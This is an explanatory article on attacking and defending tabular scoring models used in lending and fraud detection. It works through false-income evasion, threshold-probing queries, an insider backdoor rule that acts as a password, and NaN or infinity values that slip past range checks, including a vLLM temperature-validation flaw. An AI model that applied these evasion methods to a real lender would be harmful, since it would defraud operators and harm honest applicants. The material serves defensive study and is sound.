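# Extreme and contradictory inputs as attacks on deployed scoring models, and how to detect them

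## How a scoring model receives data, and where an attacker can intervene

A scoring model is a trained statistical model that turns a record into a number, which an organisation uses to make a decision. Lenders score loan applications, card issuers score payments, and security products score files and network connections. The record is usually a row of mixed values (amounts, dates, counts, categories), which researchers call tabular data to distinguish it from images and text. Part of the row often comes from the person who stands to gain from the decision. That person can lie with believable numbers. They can also submit values far outside the plausible range, or fields that contradict each other, to move the score or make the software around the model fail. Typing errors and broken data feeds produce similar values, so an operator who finds one does not yet know whether it was malicious.

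Research on such attacks began with images, and the methods do not transfer directly to tabular data. An image generally remains valid after a few pixels change, but a loan record with one altered field may describe a loan that cannot exist. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, also point out that a model for tabular data is part of a larger software system, which takes in a transaction or a file and processes it before the model receives any input.

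### From the form to the decision

In a hypothetical loan application, the applicant states a monthly income of 2,250. The lender fetches monthly debt payments of 1,125 from a credit bureau, divides them by the income, and stores a debt-to-income ratio of 0.50. According to *Improving a Credit Scoring Model by Incorporating Bank Statement Derived Features* (2016), lenders typically take applicant characteristics from an application form and often add credit-bureau checks.

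The form sends text, and a parser has to turn the characters "2,250" into a number. A parser with the wrong regional settings reads them as 2.25. Some parsers also accept text that stands for infinity or for NaN, the floating-point code for "not a number". Software vulnerability records document how those values can affect downstream code.

The next step is validation, if the operator does any. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on tabular models, shows a system that adds its own features to the user's and then checks the relations between them. If a check fails, the system quarantines the record and returns a rejection. The order of these steps matters because a check that runs before the features are added can confirm that income is a positive number, but it cannot compare income with a ratio that the lender has not yet computed.

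In mathematical terms, a function φ maps the submitted object z to a list of feature values, x = φ(z). For the invented application φ includes the division that gives 0.50. It usually includes a good deal more. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, prepared 396,030 loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender whose data many of these studies share. They filled in missing counts of mortgage accounts with the average for borrowers who had a similar total number of accounts. They turned a loan term of 36 or 60 months into 0 or 1, and spread other categories over sets of yes/no columns, a method called one-hot encoding. Then they removed implausible values with threshold filters and rescaled every continuous feature to run from 0 to 1:

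x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

One extreme record can distort this formula for everybody. Annual incomes in the raw data run from 0 to 8,706,582, with a median of 64,000, so scaling on the raw range would put three quarters of borrowers below 0.011. Filtering out extreme records before scaling can avoid this, but the lender still has to give an answer to a live applicant with an extreme income. The formula turns any income above the training maximum into a number above 1, which is outside the range of the training data.

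The model h turns x into a score h(x), often a probability, and the operator compares it with a threshold t. Simonetto and colleagues write the decision as H(x) = 1 if h(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise. In their lending data, the label 1 marks a loan to refuse, so the applicant wants a score below t.

### Who sets each value

Suppose the applicant then changes the stated income on the form to 100,000, but the lender's software keeps the ratio it stored the first time.

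| Field | Honest record | Altered record | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,250 | 100,000 | Applicant |
| Monthly debt payments | 1,125 | 1,125 | Lender, from the credit bureau |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 | Lender, by division, then stored |

Payments of 1,125 on an income of 100,000 give a ratio of 0.01125, whereas a ratio of 0.50 would require payments of 50,000. At least one of the recorded values for payments, income and ratio is therefore wrong, but we can't determine which from the arithmetic. The record is contradictory because its fields cannot all be true together, though each may be plausible by itself. Whether the change helps the applicant depends on the type of model.

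The lender could recompute the ratio after every edit, which is sound engineering but does not verify income. The contradiction would disappear, and the applicant would have a consistent false record with a far better ratio. Only outside evidence, such as a payslip, could show that the record is false.

Researchers make different assumptions about which fields the applicant controls and which the lender does. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lets a borrower influence the loan amount, income, purpose and term, but holds credit-bureau records and the platform's internal features fixed. Niewzwaag and colleagues let the applicant change income, purpose and postcode, and also debt-to-income, the revolving balance, and the share of the revolving credit limit in use. This seems to give the attacker too much control, since lenders usually take balances from a credit report and compute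 debt-to-income themselves. It also lets income and debt-to-income change independently, which is how a contradiction like the one in the table arises. An operator has to determine who controls each field by tracing where its value enters the system.

Applicants may not know that the ratio exists. Simonetto and colleagues note in TabularBench that in credit scoring, the user can alter some of the model's features, while internal processing produces the rest, often by methods the lender keeps secret. Someone who changes one visible field may therefore cause a contradiction without intending to.

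### Four kinds of constraint

TabularBench sorts the rules that bind an attacker into four kinds, which concern mutability, range, type and relation.

An immutable field is one the applicant cannot change. The Lending Club data has 19 such features, all under the lender's control. A range constraint sets a minimum or maximum value for a field. For example, a payment amount must be above zero.

A type constraint fixes what kind of value a field may hold. For example, a field for the card network can hold Visa or Mastercard, but not a mixture of the two. Attack algorithms that treat every column as a continuous number easily break this constraint. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports a test on network-traffic records with HopSkipJumpAttack, an algorithm that needs only the model's decisions. Without constraints, the algorithm put values as high as 247,739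 in the connection-state field, which should hold a category. The constrained version kept the field valid.

A relation constraint ties fields together. For a loan of amount L at monthly interest rate R over T months, the monthly instalment I has to satisfy

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 at 1 per cent a month, this gives an instalment of 332.14 over 36 months and 222.44 over 60 months. A 60-month record that still has an instalment of 332.14 therefore fails the test.

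Software can check range, type and relation rules using only the record itself. These rules, which every genuine record must satisfy, are called integrity constraints. Checking immutability requires comparing the record with the bureau's or the lender's own copy.

In the 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues also measure how badly a record breaks each rule, using a penalty that equals zero when the record complies. For a rule a ≤ b the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for a rule a = b it is |a − b|. On the ratio rule, the unaltered loan record has a penalty of |0.50 − 1,125/2,250| = 0, and the altered one has |0.50 − 1,125/100,000| ≈ 0.49. They devised the penalties to steer an attack algorithm towards valid records, but an operator could also use them to check records, with a small tolerance for rounding.

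Relations between fields are the rules that researchers most often leave out. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 considered mutability and 28 considered relations. Only 13 considered both as well as structural rules such as type and range. A published attack success rate may therefore include records that a one-line check would have stopped.

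### Impossible, rare, or merely unseen

"Out of range" can mean outside what the field allows or outside what the training data contained, and the two are easy to confuse in practice. The Lending Club rules include 94 boundary conditions, and TabularBench takes the bounds from the most extreme values in the training set, so a value outside them may still be possible.

Some values are impossible in any dataset, such as a negative number of bank accounts. An annual income of 8,706,582, about 136 times the median, is possible but very rare. The altered income in the invented record is 100,000 a month, or 1.2 million a year. This is about 18 standard deviations above the mean that Niewzwaag and colleagues report, but far below their maximum. A range check based on the minimum and maximum in their table would therefore accept it, but the ratio rule catches it.

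Real data also contain values that are hard to classify. The same table has debt-to-income ratios up to 9,999 per cent and credit-limit use up to 892 per cent. The 9,999 looks like a placeholder code, but a borrower with almost no recorded income could also have that ratio. The table also includes incomes of 0, for which the ratio has no finite value.

Other values are ordinary but absent from the training data. For example, a lender that has offered only 36-month and 60-month loans may start to offer 48-month loans. The new term passes a range check because it falls between the old ones, but an encoding of 36 as 0 and 60 as 1 has no code for it. *Input threats*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, uses "out-of-distribution" for any input that differs significantly from the training data, and "novelty" for such an input once someone has recognised it as not malicious. It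 also cautions that much anomalous input is harmless and that some malicious input looks normal.

### What an attacker wants, and what an attacker can see

Attackers usually want a better score than accurate data would earn. Some may instead want other people to score worse, for instance to shut a group out of credit. Others may try to make the scoring service crash or stall, which directly benefits them if the operator lets requests through whenever the model returns no score (engineers call this failing open).

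The standard terms for these aims are not always used consistently. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev defines an integrity violation as causing incorrect output, and an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model. Patrick Hall, a machine-learning practitioner, writes in O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* (2019) that forcing a false prediction to hurt others is sometimes called a violation of availability. Under the NIST definition, the same act would be an integrity violation.

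The changes an attacker will make depend on what they cost. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that it makes little sense to require adversarial changes to tables to be too small to notice, a requirement that much of the research takes from work on images. Their example is a fraud detector that reads a payment's amount and the device that sent it. Nobody can say whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", but it costs the fraudster something, and a payment of 2,000 dollars that gets through is worth more than one of 200. They define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker proceeds only when utility reaches a minimum margin.

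An attacker can type a monthly income of 100,000 instead of 2,250 with almost no effort, whereas forging a bureau record is much harder. Zeng and colleagues cap each change at 0.1 in standardised units, or about 6,200 a year given the spread of incomes in the Lending Club table above. The false entry raises annual income by nearly two hundred times that amount. The researchers describe their cap as a stress test, not a full account of an attacker's costs, but robustness figures obtained under it have little bearing on changes this large.

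An attacker may have access to only the decision, to the score as well, or to the full model. With only the decision, they can submit variations and watch for the answer to change. If more income never hurts an application and everything else stays fixed, ten submissions are enough to find the income at which a refusal becomes an approval, to within 100, anywhere between 2,250 and 100,000. With the score, each submission also shows whether the last change helped and by how much. With the full model, the attacker can use its gradients, if it has them (tree models do not), to compute the most effective direction of change, and need not query the live system until the end. Harder searches take more effort. OWASP estimates that a typical evasion attack takes thousands of queries without inside knowledge, and roughly a tenth of that with full knowledge. An attacker who builds the attack on a similar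 model of their own may not need to query the target.

### Altered inputs, altered training data, altered code

In the attacks described so far, known as evasion, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, for example by relabelling past loans so that the next model favours people like themselves. The OECD's summary of the NIST taxonomy lists these two, along with privacy attacks, as the categories for predictive AI. An attack can involve both evasion and poisoning. OWASP describes attackers who plant a trigger through poisoning and later submit an input that sets it off. An evasion attempt can also affect later models if the operator retrains on whatever the live system received, because an extreme record from last year's attempt may set this year's scaling range.

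Hall's O'Reilly article describes a "watermark attack", which differs from both. An insider with access to the production scoring code adds a rule that returns a favourable result for one impossible combination of inputs, an age of 0 with 99 years at an address. The training data and the model are clean. The combination works as a password because no genuine applicant will enter it by chance. Hall presents this as a plausible scenario and reports no actual case.

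Hall suggests integrity constraints on live data as one defence, and a rule that years at an address cannot exceed age would stop that record before it reached the scoring code. An insider who can edit the scoring code may also be able to edit the check, or may pick a combination that is very rare but possible, so Hall also recommends version control for the code. In a log of inputs, a record that triggers a hidden rule can look just like a typing error or a clumsy attempt at evasion. Scoring the record again with a trusted copy of the code and the model would distinguish these cases, because a favourable score would disappear if it came from a hidden rule but stay the same if it came from a weakness in the model itself.

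## What different models do with values they were not trained on

An applicant who states a monthly income of 100,000 instead of 2,250 gives the model a value far above the incomes in its training data. The model still returns a score. Whether that score favours the applicant depends on how the model extrapolates, meaning how it extends its learned pattern beyond the training data. The common families of model extrapolate differently, and most of the difference can be explained with simple algebra by working out how the score changes as one feature grows and the others stay fixed.

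### Logistic models

A logistic model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is called the logit, and a fixed formula turns it into a probability. Lenders often standardise features first, by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. Suppose a lender has fitted this model for the probability of default, p:

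logit = −1.0 + 0.9·z(ratio) − 0.8·z(income)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

In the lender's training data, monthly income has a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 1,500, and the debt-to-income ratio has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose also that the lender refuses anyone whose p is 0.30 or more.

| Record | z(ratio) | z(income) | Logit | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: income 2,250, ratio 0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
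| False income of 100,000, stored ratio of 0.50 | 2.00 | 64.67 | −50.9 | 8 × 10⁻²³ |
| False income of 100,000, recomputed ratio of 0.01125 | −2.89 | 64.67 | −55.3 | 9 × 10⁻²⁵ |

The false income lowers the default probability from a level that would clearly lead to refusal to practically zero. Each extra 1,000 of income lowers the logit by 0.53, whether income rises from 3,000 to 4,000 or from 99,000 to 100,000. The probability levels off as it approaches zero, but the logit has no lower limit, so one extreme feature can outweigh all the others. To return the false record to the score it would get with the true income, the debt-to-income ratio would have to rise to 6.29, meaning monthly payments of more than six times income.

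In the last row of the table, the lender recomputes the ratio. The mismatch with the stored 0.50 exposes the contradiction. But if the lender then accepts the income as entered, the applicant does even better, because one false entry now improves two features.

This matters more for modest lies than for absurd ones. To get p below 0.30, the applicant has to claim about 6,100 a month with the stored ratio, but only about 3,340 with a recomputed one. That is barely above the average income, and no range check would stop it. Recomputing helps the lender only if it verifies the income when the two ratios disagree, rather than simply overwriting the old value.

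### Tree ensembles

A decision tree sends each record through a series of tests, such as whether income is below 5,000, and returns the number stored at the end point, or leaf, that the record reaches. A tree ensemble adds or averages the outputs of many trees. Training places the tests, called splits, within the range of the training data, so the ensemble always has a highest split on income. Raising income further above that split cannot change the record's path through any tree.

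In this example, the model has three trees with one split each, and the applicant's other features contribute 0.8 to the logit, the same total as the constant and the ratio of 0.50 above.

| Tree | Split on monthly income | Output below the split | Output at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| B | 5,000 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| C | 8,000 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

An income of 2,250 gives a logit of 1.2 and the same default probability as before, 0.77. Any income from 8,000 upwards gives −0.4, or a probability of 0.40, and the lender still refuses. If the upper leaf of tree C held −1.0 instead, the probability would level off at 0.27, and a false income of 8,000 would get the loan just as one of 100,000 would. Because the response is flat above 8,000, an attacker gains nothing by exaggerating further, but the gain from reaching 8,000 depends on the training records in the upper leaf.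 There may be few of these, in which case the leaf's value is not very reliable.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) gives a more general account of this stability. Each tree in a boosted ensemble (trees added in sequence to correct earlier errors) bases its output on the training records in the same leaf as the new record. The weights on those records lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, however unusual the new record is. The corresponding weights in a neural network have no such limit. In an experiment on house data, the researchers replaced a growing share of the test set with records from the 10% furthest from the centre of the data. The network's error and its most extreme weights both grew faster than those of the boosted trees. These were genuine records, so the finding applies to genuine outliers as well as to manipulation.

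The same flatness prevents trees from following a real trend. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated tables from arithmetic rules, trained models on the rows with lower answers and tested them on the fifth with the highest answers. With 102 training rows per table, four tree ensembles got at most 0.2 per cent of the answers exactly right on the school-level problems. Their median R² ranged from −3.35 to −5.22, and any value below zero is worse than always guessing the average of the test answers. Ordinary linear regression had a median of −0.76. Of the nine tabular methods, only TabPFN v2.5, a network pre-trained to predict from small tables, had a positive median, at 0.76. A model that is hard to mislead with a huge number may therefore also score genuine huge numbers poorly.

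### ReLU networks

A neural network passes features through layers of units. In the widely used ReLU design, a unit computes a weighted sum t of its inputs and outputs max(0, t), so it is either off (output 0) or on (output t). As long as the same units stay on, the network computes a single linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, so the network divides the space of possible records into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

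*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this result by multiplying a record x by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards in a straight line. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of convex regions, and each class's score is linear within a region. Because a straight line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, the record eventually runs out of new regions to enter and stays in one. As α keeps growing, the class whose score has the largest slope in that region pulls ahead, and its probability approaches 1.

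The theorem requires that no two rows of V be identical within a region, because the scores of those two classes would then rise together. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. For a default model with a single logit, it means that the logit must not be completely flat in the outer region. The result holds for almost every x, with exceptions such as exact ties, and it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are confined to the range 0 to 1, but rescaled loan features can grow without limit unless the lender caps them.

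Operators cannot fix the problem by adjusting the network's output. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment, divides the logits by a constant to make a model less confident, but dividing a logit of −50.9 by 2 still leaves a default probability of about 10⁻¹¹. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help either, as Hein and colleagues point out, because the model is highly confident on these records.

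A loan applicant can't multiply the whole record by ten, because the credit bureau supplies part of it. The version of the theorem in *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) is more relevant here, because only one feature grows. It requires that V has no zero entries in the outer region and that the growing feature affects each class score differently. The paper also shows that uncertainty estimates from several methods, including some that compare many networks, settle at a fixed level as the feature grows. That level need not be high, so it doesn't reliably mark the record as strange.

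Neither theorem determines which class wins, and for an applicant that is the important question. Consider a small network that gives our applicant, with a ratio of 0.50, this logit:

logit = 0.8 − 0.8·z(income) + 1.0·max(0, z(income) − 3)

The network is identical to the logistic model up to an income of 7,500. Above that, the last unit turns on and the logit rises by 0.2 per standard deviation. At 100,000 the logit reaches 10.7, which gives a default probability of 0.99998. Only the few training borrowers who earned more than 7,500 determine that unit's weight. A weight of 0.8 would have made the score flat, as in a tree ensemble, and a weight of 0.5 would have given the applicant near-certain approval. Someone who submits an absurdly high income to a network may be refused because of it, and would have to test the model to find out.

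According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly become linear outside the training range. The paper's theorems do not cover smooth units such as GELU, which newer networks often use. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

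#### Evidence on real records

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested the effect of corrupting a single feature in hospital data. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from 588 features, then multiplied one random feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the test set. They repeated this a hundred times for each model and factor, and measured how well the model's uncertainty separated corrupted records from the originals. Most models did much worse than chance, meaning they tended to be more confident about the corrupted records than the originals, and larger factors made the result worse.

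Two methods that model the data itself, rather than the outcome, did flag the corrupted records, as did two kinds of Bayesian or near-Bayesian network. One of these networks predicted death poorly, scoring about 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the other models scored 0.82 to 0.85. The experiment covers accidental corruption, and a clinical model has no applicant trying to influence it. But it shows that the theory describes what happens with real tabular data at multiples an attacker could easily type.

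Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that across eight image and text datasets, predictions drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. The constant was close to the best guess possible without looking at the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so its fixed terms dominated the output. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result from Hein and colleagues, because the two studies considered different kinds of input. Kang and colleagues studied inputs that were different in kind, such as sketches instead of photographs, and their theoretical analysis limits the size of the input. Hein and colleagues let the size grow without limit, which is closer to the case of a false income. Kang and colleagues also report that the drift did not occur for adversarial inputs,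 and they ran no tests on tabular records.

Even when a network's predictions do drift towards the average on unfamiliar inputs, this may not protect a lender. Without any input, the best guess is the overall default rate. If 20 per cent of past borrowers defaulted and the lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk is 30 per cent or more, it will approve everyone for whom the network falls back on the average.

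#### Attempts to repair the confidence

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace fixed weights with a bell-shaped range of plausible ones. If m is the average logit and s its standard deviation, they approximate the corrected logit as

m / √(1 + (π/8)·s²)

Far from the data, m and s both grow in proportion to the input, so their ratio levels off and confidence stays below 1. Doing this for the last layer of the network is enough. The limit on confidence can still be very close to 1. In the logistic example, if the income weight is −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and everything else is treated as certain, the corrected logit levels off at about −12.8 as income grows, which is a default probability of 3 in a million. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the default probability levels off at 0.04. The lender would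 approve in both cases.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that their correction does not move the 0.5 decision boundary. They present this as an advantage because accuracy does not suffer. But a lender that decides at 0.5 will also make the same decision on every false record as before. The correction is useful mainly when a later step uses the probability itself and handles uncertain cases differently.

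Other proposals aim to make a model completely uncertain far from its training data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) extends the Bayesian approach to do this, and *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) modifies a classifier so that its probabilities are provably close to equal beyond a stated distance. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) adds a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and proves that the combined confidence falls with distance. Hein and colleagues showed that an older design, the radial basis function network, already has this property, because its score depends on the input's distance from training records and approaches zero as that distance grows.

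With two classes, equal probabilities mean a 0.5 probability of default. The lender in our example would refuse such an applicant, which stops people who state a false income but also turns away anyone whose income really is that high. An output that means "don't know" needs its own route, such as a request for documents. Otherwise, a threshold that was not chosen with such cases in mind determines whether the applicant is refused or approved.

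### Ordinary values in combinations that never occur

A record can be far from all training data even when none of its values is unusual, partly because the possible combinations of values can far outnumber the training records. Dividing each of ten features into five bands gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. The 396,030 Lending Club loans in the study by Niewzwaag and colleagues would fill only about 4 per cent of them even if no two loans shared a combination.

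Rules that relate fields to each other leave much more of the input space without genuine records. If the ratio always equals payments divided by income, then all genuine records lie on a surface in the space of those three fields. A record with an income of 6,000, payments of 1,125 and a ratio of 0.50 lies off that surface, because its ratio should be 0.1875. Yet its income and ratio are each two standard deviations above average, which is uncommon but not alarming.

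The Mahalanobis distance can measure how odd the pair is. It gives a record's distance from the average in standard deviations, after allowing for correlation. Suppose income and ratio have a correlation of −0.8 in the training data, since people with higher incomes tend to have lower ratios. A record two standard deviations above average on income and two below on ratio has a distance of 2.1. A record two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 6.3. A check on either field alone would treat these two records the same way.

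The contradiction doesn't affect the logistic model's score either, because the model adds a term for income and a term for the ratio but has no term for whether they agree. It gives the record above a default probability of 0.31, slightly too high for approval.

Tree ensembles are less predictable on unseen combinations of values than on a single growing feature. Random forests average training values, so they cannot predict anything above the largest training target. Cheng and colleagues state this limit for all tree ensembles, but boosted trees add their outputs together and can exceed it. Suppose the training records have a target of 0 when neither of two features is high and 1 when only one is. Boosted one-split trees can fit these records perfectly by adding 1 for each high feature, but they then predict 2 for a record where both are high. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed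 Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) counts 385,214 possible combinations of leaves in a model with only eight trees, against about 20,600 records in the dataset, so most combinations never occur in the data.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment also shows that a range check on inputs reveals little. In 82.3 per cent of their difficult test rows, every main input was inside its training range, yet nearly all the answers were higher than any in training. The inputs in those rows did not contradict each other, so the rows are evidence about unseen combinations in general, not about contradictory inputs specifically.

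### Clipping, scaling, binning and monotonic constraints

Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the lender clips z at 4, every monthly income above 9,000 counts as 9,000. The false income with the stored ratio now gives a logit of −1.0 + 1.8 − 3.2 = −2.4 and a default probability of about 0.08. This is far higher than 8 × 10⁻²³, and the difference matters if the lender uses the probability to set an interest rate or a credit limit. The decision does not change, because 0.08 is still below 0.30. If the lender also recomputes the ratio and uses the result, the probability drops to 0.001.

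A tighter limit would change the decision, at a price.

| Treatment of income (ratio 0.50 throughout) | p for a false 100,000 | p for a genuine 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 0.004 |
| Clip at 4 standard deviations (9,000) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Clip at 2 standard deviations (6,000) | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With clipping at 2, the model rejects the false application but also rejects the genuine high earner. No choice of limit can separate the two, because clipping turns both incomes into the same number before they reach the model. Clipping also turns an impossible value into an ordinary-looking one, so any range check has to run before it.

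Robust scaling replaces the mean and standard deviation with the median and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data. This keeps a few extreme training values from distorting the scale, but it does not limit extreme inputs. With a median of 3,000 and an interquartile range of 2,000, an income of 100,000 still becomes 48.5. To see the effect on the scale, suppose the lender has 10,000 training incomes with our mean and standard deviation, and adds one of about 725,500 a month, the largest in the Lending Club data. The standard deviation jumps from 1,500 to about 7,400, and a clip at four standard deviations moves from 9,000 to about 32,600, while the median and interquartile range hardly change. Robust scaling is therefore most useful in combination with clipping, particularly if the lender retrains on data that may contain earlier attacks. By itself, it does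 little harm to genuine applicants, because it does not discard any information about them.

Binning sorts values into bands and gives each band its own weight. With boundaries at 2,500, 5,000 and 8,000, a binned logistic model can reproduce the three-tree example exactly. As with clipping, the model treats all values in the top band the same, so exaggerating beyond the top boundary gains nothing. However, the prediction jumps at each boundary. In that example, raising a stated income from 4,999 to 5,000 cuts the predicted default probability from 0.65 to 0.50, while the original logistic model's prediction would barely change. This penalizes honest applicants just below a boundary and lets anyone who finds the boundary benefit from a tiny lie. The lender can at least create a separate band for values above the training maximum and send those applications to a person.

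A monotonic constraint forces the score to move in only one direction as a feature rises. A lender might require that, with everything else fixed, more income never increases the predicted risk. That would rule out the network above, whose prediction reversed at 7,500. It would also prevent an attacker from finding cases where a worse-looking application gets a better score. In his O'Reilly article, Hall includes monotonic boosted trees among the models that are accurate but easier to document and debug.

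A monotonicity constraint does not protect against a false income. Our logistic model is already monotonic in both features, and the attack still works on it. The constraint guarantees that overstating income never hurts, which makes the attacker's search simpler. It may also discard a useful signal. If borrowers who claim extraordinary incomes default more often than others, perhaps because many of the claims are untrue, only an unconstrained model can learn this. A constrained model also scores genuine exceptions less accurately wherever the real relationship changes direction.

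None of the four compares the stated income with anything outside the application, so a false figure of 3,340 gets past all of them. They limit how much one number can distort the score, but a lender still needs integrity constraints to catch contradictions and documents to catch lies that are consistent with the rest of the application.

Hall recommends that organisations run this kind of sensitivity analysis on their own models to find values and combinations that cause large swings in the score, and then screen live data for them. The calculation assumes that the input reaches the model unchanged, but a real application form might reject a six-digit monthly income, or the parser might change it. The weights and thresholds are invented, and a real attacker would rarely know the true ones. The calculation also doesn't measure how often people try such inputs, or how many of the strange values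 in a lender's records were typing errors.

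## Missing, infinite and malformed values in vulnerability records

The calculations so far assume that every feature is an ordinary number. If an applicant types "nan" or "1e999" into the income field, the model may instead receive NaN ("not a number") or infinity, and may not return a score that the surrounding software can use. Security researchers report flaws of this kind in public vulnerability records, which usually list the affected versions and the fix.

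### NaN and infinity

Almost all computers store decimal numbers in a format that the IEEE 754 standard defines. The format reserves codes for positive infinity, negative infinity and NaN. Infinity results when a number is too large to store, which in the usual 64-bit version means above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. NaN results from operations with no meaningful answer, such as 0/0 or infinity minus infinity. In the loan example, monthly payments of 1,125 on an income of 0 give an infinite debt-to-income ratio, and no payments on an income of 0 give NaN. (Python's own division stops with an error in both cases, but NumPy, its main numerical library, returns the special values.)

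People can also submit these values directly. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University warns in its coding rules that a standard C input function accepts the words INF, INFINITY and NAN in upper or lower case. Python's number conversion accepts them too. Blocking these words is not enough, because "1e999" looks like an ordinary number but becomes infinity when converted.

If a and b are ordinary numbers, a is less than, equal to, or greater than b. NaN has no position on the number line, so IEEE 754 adds a fourth relation, "unordered", which applies whenever either value is NaN. The test a ≤ b is true only if the relation is "less than" or "equal", so it is false when either value is NaN. For the same reason, a < b, a > b, a ≥ b and a = b are also false, even when NaN is compared with itself.

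For ordinary numbers, "not above 0.8" and "at most 0.8" mean the same thing. For NaN they don't. Suppose a fraud model gives riskier payments a higher score, and the operator can write the decision in either of two ways:

```
if score > 0.8:   block      else: approve
if score <= 0.8:  approve    else: block
```

If the score is NaN, the test in the first line is false, so the program runs the "else" branch and approves the payment. The test in the second line is also false, but its "else" branch blocks the payment.

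| Score | Block if score > 0.8 | Approve only if score ≤ 0.8 | Approve only if 0 ≤ score ≤ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 0.9 | Block | Block | Block |
| NaN | **Approve** | Block | Block |
| Positive infinity | Block | Block | Block |
| Negative infinity | **Approve** | **Approve** | Block |

The second rule still approves negative infinity, which is below 0.8, so the operator also needs a lower limit. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, gives a similar example in its Python guide. A function checks whether an account has money, returning "false" if the balance is zero or less and "true" otherwise. It returns "true" for a balance of NaN.

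Inputs need to be checked as well as scores. In the logistic model from the previous section, an infinite income gives a logit of minus infinity and a default probability of exactly 0, which passes every rule in the table. A NaN income normally makes the logit NaN, but clipping can hide it. The Python expression max(−4, min(4, z)) returns 4 when z is NaN, because `min` keeps its first argument unless the second is smaller. The model then treats "nan" as an income of 9,000 a month. With the stored ratio of 0.50, the default probability is 0.08 and the lender approves the loan. Reordering the arguments can return −4 or NaN instead.

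Tree ensembles can also return an ordinary-looking score when an input is NaN. If the three-tree model tests whether income is below each split, NaN fails every test and ends up in the three high-income leaves, for a default probability of 0.40. If the code tests whether income is at or above each split, NaN ends up in the low-income leaves, for a probability of 0.77. Some libraries, including XGBoost, learn during training which branch to use for missing values.

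### The temperature check in vLLM

vLLM is an open-source program that runs large language models and handles requests to them. One of its flaws, CVE-2026-54235, involves the comparison problem described above. (CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the standard catalogue of publicly reported software flaws.) According to the official record, MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), versions before 0.23.1rc0 accepted NaN and positive infinity as a "temperature", the setting that controls how much randomness the model uses when it picks each word.

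OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3405* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, includes the code for vLLM's temperature check, which raised an error if the temperature was less than 0.0. The check rejected negative infinity but accepted NaN, because the comparison is false for NaN. The advisory also blames floating-point rules for letting positive infinity through, but that comparison was correct, since infinity is not negative. Positive infinity passed because the code had no upper limit. Both accepted values then reached the graphics processor, where they could crash the worker process and degrade the service for all users. The advisory recommends checking that the temperature is finite and returning an error to the sender if it is not.

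The case shows that experienced developers can write a range check that NaN passes, and that the result can be a crash. It does not show that anyone changed a score, because temperature is a request setting rather than a feature that a model scores. The severity rating, 6.9 out of 10, reflects a low impact on availability and none on integrity. A lender with the same check on its income field would have the same gap, but the consequences would depend on its model and decision rule.

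### Other flaws from 2025 and 2026

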